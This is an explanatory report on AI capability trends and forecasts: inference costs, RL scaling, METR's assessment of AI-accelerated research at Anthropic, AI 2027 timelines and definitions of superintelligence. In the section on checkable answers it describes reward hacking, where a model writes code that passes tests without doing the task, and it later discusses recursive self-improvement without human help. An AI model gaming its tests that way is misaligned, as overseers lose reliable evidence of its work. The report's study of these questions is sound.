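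The price of a given level of ability falls quickly, however. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost fell by a factor of three in eight months, which is equivalent to a factor of about five a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that prices in general fall by a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, a task that costs 100 times what users can afford would become affordable in two to three years.

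Reasoning is getting cheaper because developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, new chips perform each operation more cheaply, and models learn to reason more concisely. RL itself also reduces the number of tokens needed for a given score. In Ord's measurements, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 for the same result, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5. Ord considers this a meagre return on each tenfold increase in RL compute, but it cuts the cost of each answer by about two-thirds for a company answering millions of questions a day.

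The rate may overstate savings on real work, because small models that imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. Epoch AI also suspects that below some size a model cannot be a good general-purpose agent, however well its developer trains it. Falling prices help least at the frontier, because abilities are most expensive when they are new. Whether that expense matters depends on the work it replaces. Paying $50,000 for an answer makes sense if it saves a year of an engineer's work, but not if it saves only an afternoon.

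Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. If inference keeps its share of that spending and the cost of a given task falls fivefold a year, Anthropic could do about 20 times as much work of the same difficulty each year as it did the year before. It could use the extra capacity to serve more customers or to let its models reason for longer, but demand has recently grown faster than supply. High cost therefore delays the widespread use of an ability after it is first demonstrated, probably by a few years at most if the ability is 100 times too expensive at first.

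### Beyond checkable answers

RL needs problems as well as compute. Khatri and colleagues scaled up their runs by training repeatedly on the same 53,000 mathematics problems, and each problem stops being useful once the model can reliably solve it. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied problems of the right difficulty.

RL can reward the wrong behavior even on problems with automatic checks. If a model writes a program that passes its tests without doing the task, RL rewards that program as much as one that works. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, each a set of tasks with its own scoring rules. Kaplan warns that intense training can amplify the effects of a mistake in even one of them, and 机器之心 reports that some recent alignment incidents involved faulty environments.

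Essays, business plans and research proposals have no answer key, so developers can instead use a learned grader, a model that scores each attempt, often after training on human judgements. Microsoft trained one version of MAI-Thinking-1 for science and mathematics, another for programming and tool use, and a third for helpfulness and safety, partly using signals of what people prefer. It then combined the three into a single model. Learned graders can also score the intermediate steps of a long task, so the model receives rewards along the way instead of a single one at the end. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that this gives more information than a right-or-wrong reward but takes more inference compute.

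A grader's accuracy is a harder problem than cost. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts at a difficult task are good, and a grader accepts 95% of the good attempts and 10% of the bad ones. Bad attempts are so much more common that they make up two thirds of what the grader accepts. Training then mostly reinforces bad work, especially work that looks good to the grader. An exact check, such as a proof checker, avoids this problem.

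The curves from Khatri and colleagues and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* cover mathematics, coding and planning, so we can't use them to forecast how RL will scale on open-ended work. That depends largely on how quickly graders improve. If the grader in the example accepted only 1% of bad attempts instead of 10%, good work would make up 83% of what it accepted. Graders are themselves language models, so better pretraining could improve them, and RL could then extend to work that nobody can check automatically.

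## Could AI that does AI research speed up the gains?

Every gain described so far depended on researchers who thought of a change, wrote the code and ran the experiments. AI now does part of that work. If a better model speeds up its developer's research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the research further. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI designs and trains its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point. But the feedback loop can start while people still direct the research. It needs no breakthrough, because finding small improvements faster is enough.

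*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps. A better model provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. A weak effect at any step can stop progress from accelerating.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Suppose that AI does all the research, hardware stays fixed, and experiments never hold the work up. What happens next depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles:

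efficiency ∝ (cumulative research input)^r

Each doubling of cumulative input takes twice as much work as the last. But efficiency also grows by a factor of 2^r with each doubling, so the same chips do research 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| Doublings of research input | Months elapsed, r = 0.5 | Efficiency, r = 0.5 | Months elapsed, r = 1.5 | Efficiency, r = 1.5 |
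|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.4× | 6 | 2.8× |
| 2 | 14.5 | 2× | 10.2 | 8× |
| 3 | 26.5 | 2.8× | 13.2 | 23× |
| 4 | 43.5 | 4× | 15.4 | 64× |

With r at 0.5, efficiency doubles in 14.5 months, and the next doubling takes 29 months. With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 20 months. Real software can't improve without limit, so r would have to fall at some point. Even if r is below 1, full automation could bring a large one-time gain. Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

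Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency doubles 1.5 times while inputs double once, r is 1.5. This estimate can be too high because some algorithms help more as training compute grows, so part of the measured gain may come from larger training runs, which fixed hardware would not allow.

Davidson thinks the real error is small. In his example of a company comparing its 2025 and 2026 methods, the correction lowers the year's gain from 1.74 doublings to 1.32, which would reduce r by 24%. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to 1.14, which still allows acceleration, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, which does not. If r is close to 1, even a small correction could therefore change whether the estimate allows acceleration.

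### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators spent eleven weeks inside the company, doing the work of about 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

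METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's AECI score, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The score has recently risen about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

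Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos.

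METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, so without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw signs that it might soon.

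Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

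Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

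### Did AI cause the acceleration?

nostalgebraist's simpler explanation is that Anthropic's pace doubled when it adopted large-scale RL for reasoning, as OpenAI's had in 2024, when coding agents were too weak for anyone to credit them. If AI assistance had caused a second, separate acceleration in late 2025, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's pace seems to have doubled once, at different times.

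The explanation is plausible because adopting RL can make later improvement faster as well as produce a single jump. In Epoch AI's analysis, reasoning models kept improving faster than other models. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. RL may therefore have started the acceleration, and AI assistance may have sustained it since.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the scores well. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mention hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another favours an explanation that doesn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

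OpenAI's models could help distinguish between the explanations. OpenAI had already adopted large-scale RL in 2024, so a second acceleration in its models would need another cause, such as AI assistance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored above Epoch AI's trend line in November 2026, but a shift in the scale and OpenAI's improved pretraining could explain that without AI assistance.

The two accounts also lead to different predictions. If RL caused the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new rate or slow down when RL can't take a larger share of compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when the time horizon was still growing tenfold a year. If AI assistance is the main cause, the rate should rise again as the models improve, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly. A steady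 rate would therefore fit both accounts.

Anthropic could provide a better test by publishing how fast its pretraining methods have improved, because AI assistance should speed up research on both pretraining and RL, whereas adopting RL for reasoning would not make pretraining more efficient. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them. For now, the evidence that Anthropic sped up is much stronger than the public evidence that AI was the main reason.

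### How much more productive are researchers?

Anthropic's staff report rapidly growing productivity gains from AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that the median researcher said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and that the average estimate for Mythos Preview was four times. By autumn, informal estimates for the company's internal models had reached about 12 times.

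A fourfold productivity gain is a stronger claim than it may seem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one straightforward reading, which is that AI helps as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings as well as coding. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the true gain from Mythos at about 1.6 times.

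Other surveys give lower figures than Anthropic's. In a METR (2026) survey, the median respondent said AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR expects the speed figure to overstate the gain in value, because people can spend the time they save on less important work. An earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

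Measurements of output are more objective but harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. This estimate assumes that each line of code was as useful and concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. At OpenAI, agents completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours unaided in March and 46% in October, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026).

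METR has also proposed comparing people and agents directly using the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people catch up with agents. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, possibly because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon run out, while people can keep finding new kinds.

METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a model-training competition. Interviews with two experienced contributors suggested that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then gave agents six long runs, starting from a recent record of 85.56 seconds. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation in the timings and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, with expenditure horizons of up to about $3,000. At the human rate,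 $3,000 buys a gain of only about 1.2%.

So these agents had little effect on the speedrun when they worked alone. Newer models may do better, and the test did not measure how much agents help the people who use them. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks this share was inflated because its agents had constant access to 32 H100 chips and probably used them wastefully. Still, the high share shows why faster thinking may not speed up research by the same amount.

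### Do experiments limit the loop?

A researcher who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, four times as much effective labour makes methods improve twice as fast. The effect on overall progress is smaller still, because overall progress also depends on training compute. If methods account for 60% of progress and training compute for 40%, the formula gives these results:

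| Labour speed-up | Methods improve | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.3× as fast | 1.2× as fast |
| 4× | 2× as fast | 1.6× as fast |
| 10× | 3.2× as fast | 2.3× as fast |

The first two rows agree with other estimates. Todd calculates that Greenblatt's 1.6-fold gain would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, and Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain would less than double its speed. Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling and concludes that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by a factor of four to nine. She raises the figure to perhaps ten today because faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner. That is close to the staff's estimate of 12, though neither number is precise.

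In the square root formula, research speed has no ceiling, because enough labour could always make up for scarce compute. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and in Cotra's formula it is 1. At lower values, research speed with fixed compute hits a ceiling, however much labour is added. The next table shows how much faster methods improve with fixed experiment compute, if labour and compute start out equally important.

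| Labour speed-up | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.6× | 2× | 2.3× |
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 10× | 30× |
| Unlimited | 2× | No limit | No limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, compute and labour could easily replace each other. In a second model, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, neither was much use without the other. The result therefore depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones.

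Davidson argues that METR's findings rule out the strongest bottleneck theories, because progress roughly doubled while only labour sped up. The tables support him if METR's central estimates are right. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour would make methods improve only twice as fast and overall progress 1.6 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, which is more than an elasticity of 0.5 allows. But at the low end of METR's range, where progress was only 1.3 times as fast, an elasticity of 0.5 is still possible.

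Even Davidson considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, which he has always considered the strongest version of the objection. Researchers with more labour can at first get more from their existing hardware, for instance by fixing bugs before a run starts or choosing more informative experiments, but those savings run out. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

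### An avalanche in pretraining?

OpenAI expects that AI could soon transform pretraining research in particular. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote in November 2026 that a rapid series of fundamental advances, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, has already contributed to insights about pretraining.

The rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 is not good evidence that AI has begun to speed up the gains by doing research. gw attributes the fall mostly to two years of human research that reached OpenAI's models at the same time. The fit by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham shows how quickly the loss fell, but it can't show which ideas came from people and which came from AI.

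Mathematical proofs are also easier to check than pretraining ideas. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so a developer can generate many attempts and keep those that work. METR notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on training compute to learn how valuable a new pretraining method is. Developers can test many ideas on small models first, but those tests can miss methods that help only at large scale. AI could therefore produce promising pretraining ideas much faster than a company can find out which of them work.

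## What do forecasters expect over the next few years, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

Forecasts for the next few years differ partly because forecasters disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development, and partly because they start from different evidence. Some extend a trend in measured ability, some project effective compute and estimate ability from it, and others ask experts or people with good forecasting records.

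### Extending the time horizon to 2028

Public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the doubling time stays constant, then

horizon after m months = 27 hours × 2^(m/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. The table compares the current rate with the older one of seven months.

| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
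|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| November 2027 | 270 hours | 89 hours |
| November 2028 | 2,700 hours | 290 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 2,700 hours is about 16 months of one person's work, and 290 hours is about seven weeks. Either figure would mean that a model completes half of the self-contained, checkable tasks that take a person that long. It would not mean that the model itself runs for that long. It also would not mean that the model could replace an employee for 16 months, because few jobs consist of one task with complete instructions and an automatic check at the end.

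The model would also be unreliable at that length. By METR's formula, a model with a 2,700-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 270 hours if β is 0.6, or up to 690 hours if β is 1. If the 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal work persisted, even 690 hours would correspond to about 21 hours of that work.

Errors in the starting point matter less than errors in the rate. ErnestScribbler found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which equals about four months of progress at the current rate. The 2028 figure is nine times higher with the shorter of the two doubling times than with the longer one. If the 3.6-month doubling time is off by even 10%, the figure could be anywhere from 1,800 to 4,600 hours.

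Such a forecast would be hard to check. At $150 an hour, one human attempt at a 2,700-hour task would cost about $400,000, so METR could hardly time people on dozens of such tasks.

Todd reports that many people expect the doubling time to keep shrinking, because a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A reader of his post objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can build a major feature in a few weeks can't automatically guide the development of a million-line program. The horizon's faster doubling since 2024 doesn't settle the argument, because better reinforcement learning could have caused it without giving models a general skill at long tasks.

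### Converting compute into ability

A forecast can instead start with effective compute. If it grows 12-fold a year, an ability that needs 1,000 times today's level would arrive in 2.8 years, and one that needs 100,000 times would arrive in 4.6 years. Forecasters have to estimate the required amount indirectly, because nobody can measure it before a model has the ability.

The AI Futures Project's model originally used the time horizon to forecast the arrival of an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in this approach. They did not know what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

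They now prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. If uplift is 2 today and the excess over 1 doubles every six months, uplift would reach 3 after six months, 5 after a year and 17 after two years. This measure is more relevant to whether a company still needs human engineers, but it depends on productivity estimates, which people often get wrong.

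In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI forecasts progress only on tasks where models already improve with scale, so it doesn't have to choose a threshold. By 2030, it expects AI to write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols. The forecast assumes that investment will keep growing and that performance on these tasks will keep improving with scale.

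Epoch AI treats these abilities as a minimum and declines to predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task. Current benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and models had made little progress on some testable ones. The report's example was proving a substantial new theorem without human help, which models did many times in 2026, about a year after the report came out. Forecasts that extend existing progress can therefore miss an ability that starts near zero, even when it arrives soon.

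### Why some forecasters expect automated research in 2027

The AI Futures Project now gives some of the earliest dates. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

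METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. If progress is twice as fast as before, and would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, then AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways, and the table shows five of them. Research taste is skill at deciding which experiments are worth running.

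| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | Progress continues at its recent pace without speeding up further. |
| Productivity gains reported by staff | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and the gains keep growing exponentially. |
| Automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 | The trend in Anthropic's own figures continues. |
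| Productivity gain per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps raising productivity by a larger factor than the last. |
| The full AI Futures Model | Median of February 2027 | AI already speeds progress up 1.7-fold, and further automation speeds it up more. |

The dates are close together, but the methods are far from independent because most rely on recent data from one company or on METR's estimate. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence supporting that estimate. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's overall pace is only 1.3 times the old one, and the same calculation gives AI a factor of about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 as an estimate for May, so much of their reason for moving the forecast forward would disappear. Their model also gives a later date than February when they require it to match both that May estimate and November's.

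Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The article links this to AI speeding up research, which could start a runaway loop. In the spring, before METR's assessment, Todd expected something like artificial general intelligence (AGI) in three to four years if existing trends continued, or one to two if they accelerated.

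Automating AI research early need not lead to runaway progress. Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating.

### Forecasts of slower growth

Vladimir Nesov expects pretraining compute to grow steadily until about 2028. Models trained between 2028 and 2030 on 2-gigawatt systems might use 900 times as much compute as GPT-4, or about 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. He then expects growth to slow unless an AI company earns around a trillion dollars a year. Even with that revenue, the next comparable step might not come until the mid-2030s, because chip factories would need years to expand. His main assumption is that revenue limits how much larger training systems can get.

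This forecast is about pretraining compute, and performance could keep rising through better methods or reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, in its article on construction times, goes further and expects slower compute growth to slow AI progress too, because labs would run fewer or smaller experiments and so find fewer improvements. That forecast assumes investors wait to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. They might commit sooner if benchmarks predicted economic returns better, or if governments backed a very large project.

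These forecasts are compatible with early automation. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over research in 2027, before the slowdown that Nesov describes. If automation takes five years longer, it will have to happen while compute is growing more slowly. A fairly small disagreement about the current pace can therefore lead to a large one about when automation will arrive.

Forecasters also disagree about how quickly better models will affect society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI affects society. For example, a model might propose thousands of promising drugs, but each would still need years of clinical trials.

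They don't treat such delays as fixed. Better computer simulations might replace some tests, and regulators could redesign the approval process. The forecast depends on how fast institutions make these changes, which we can't predict from compute trends. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about medicine. It expects that nearly all drugs approved by 2030 will have already been in development in 2025.

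Kapoor and colleagues also question how close AI is to automating research. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and performance on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which should show whether the gap is growing. The result so far is evidence against full automation in 2026, but only weak evidence about 2028.

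### How earlier forecasts fared

Recent forecasts mostly underestimated measured AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, himself and superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting geopolitical events. Many of the predictions came from LEAP, a panel that puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public.

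| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
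| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Most other forecasts for the two tests were lower than Todd's, so they missed by even more. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small gains on hard tests. Under the formula behind the ECI, with a equal to 1, a model needs 0.71 units of ability to go from 2% to 4% and 0.81 units to go from 10% to 20%, but only 0.20 units to go from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next time will therefore forecast too low a score.

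Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of this kind by December 2027, because he thought solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier than finding new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it.

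Researchers can also be wrong about what AI can already do. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2022 survey in which researchers expected AI to sort previously unknown objects into classes by 2025, though Asterisk says it could already do so in 2021. Only 17% of the researchers invited replied, so the answers may not represent the field.

Well-known public predictions, by contrast, have often overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled forecasts, a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters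 in general. In Todd's comparison, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by 2026.

### Counting orders of magnitude, and predicting a wall

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential forecast based on compute in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year after GPT-4, so effective compute would grow about tenfold a year. At that rate, training compute would be about 1.9 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's by December 2026. Grok 4, the largest known training run, used only 1.4 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most 0.7 orders of magnitude more.

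His estimate for compute was therefore too high for the runs whose size we know. His estimate for efficiency may have been too low, if recent methods have improved as quickly as some developers suggest. The two errors could cancel out, but nobody can measure effective compute well enough to tell. He also thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, a forecast that has not yet been resolved.

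In late 2024, some people announced that scaling had hit a wall. They were partly right about OpenAI's pretraining, but anyone who concluded that AI as a whole would stall was wrong, because they assumed that progress depended on a single stage of training.

The early 2026 forecast that the time horizon would return to its older, slower growth had not come true by November. It assumed that developers would soon be unable to keep increasing reinforcement learning compute so quickly. But the forecast allowed until 2027 for the slowdown, so it could still prove right.

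Some forecasts missed by less than it first seemed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, with a horizon of about 12 hours, which made the forecast look much too low. By November, the longest horizon was 27 hours, close to the forecast. Growth from five to 27 hours in a year implies a doubling time of about five months, although METR changed its tasks in between.

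### The moving dates of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), has attracted as much argument as any recent forecast. In it, AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence within 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but readers often missed that their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were later.

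FutureSearch, which contributed to the original timeline forecast, reports that during 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI better than the best engineers at an AI company moved later again, to 2029, and Eli Lifland's to about 2032. Kokotajlo cited better models of the timeline and slightly slower progress than he had expected. After one of these changes, the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had earlier called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science", published a post titled *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*.

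In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

Their dates had already begun to move earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group's estimate of how much AI speeds up research was five months ahead of the scenario, though most measures had been behind it in the summer. Revenue was ahead too, with Anthropic earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario.

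The definitions changed between these updates, so the dates are not exactly comparable. Even so, the forecasts moved later and then earlier by years in response to a few months of evidence. The November dates could easily move again, especially if METR revises its estimate for Anthropic.

### Why a good record doesn't settle the date

In a survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 (roughly, AI that can do every task better than people) predicted recent benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later, so the survey gives little reason to trust one group's dates over the other's.

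Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take decades. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031 at the time of a tweet Epoch AI cites, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmark scores track progress towards AI that can do all human work, so both could predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

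## Would continued improvement amount to superintelligence?

Forecasters who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive often also disagree about what would count as superintelligence. The best-known definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect whose performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". It doesn't specify which humans, or how much counts as "greatly". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes another definition, from the philosopher David Chalmers, which requires AI to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

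The "Levels of AGI" scale, from researchers at Google DeepMind, rates performance and breadth separately. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the scale as running from level 0, no AI, to level 5, which outperforms 100% of humans. The chess program Stockfish is at level 5 among narrow systems. For general systems, the paper's table lists level 5, superintelligence, as "not yet achieved".

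*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence more strictly. The system has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology, because better tools make people more capable, and people who could use a superintelligence would match it at everything.

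*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to make the threshold measurable. It groups tasks into families and compares the AI's average score in each family with that of a group of experts:

margin = (AI's average − experts' average) / (s/√n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the score differences, and n is the number of tasks in the family. To count as a superintelligence, an AI needs a margin of, for example, 2 in every family and must meet other conditions, such as sustained self-improvement. But the margin measures how certain it is that the AI leads, so even a tiny lead can reach 2 if there are enough tasks. If the AI averages 81 points, the experts average 80 and s is 10, the margin is 0.5 on 25 tasks and 2 on 400.

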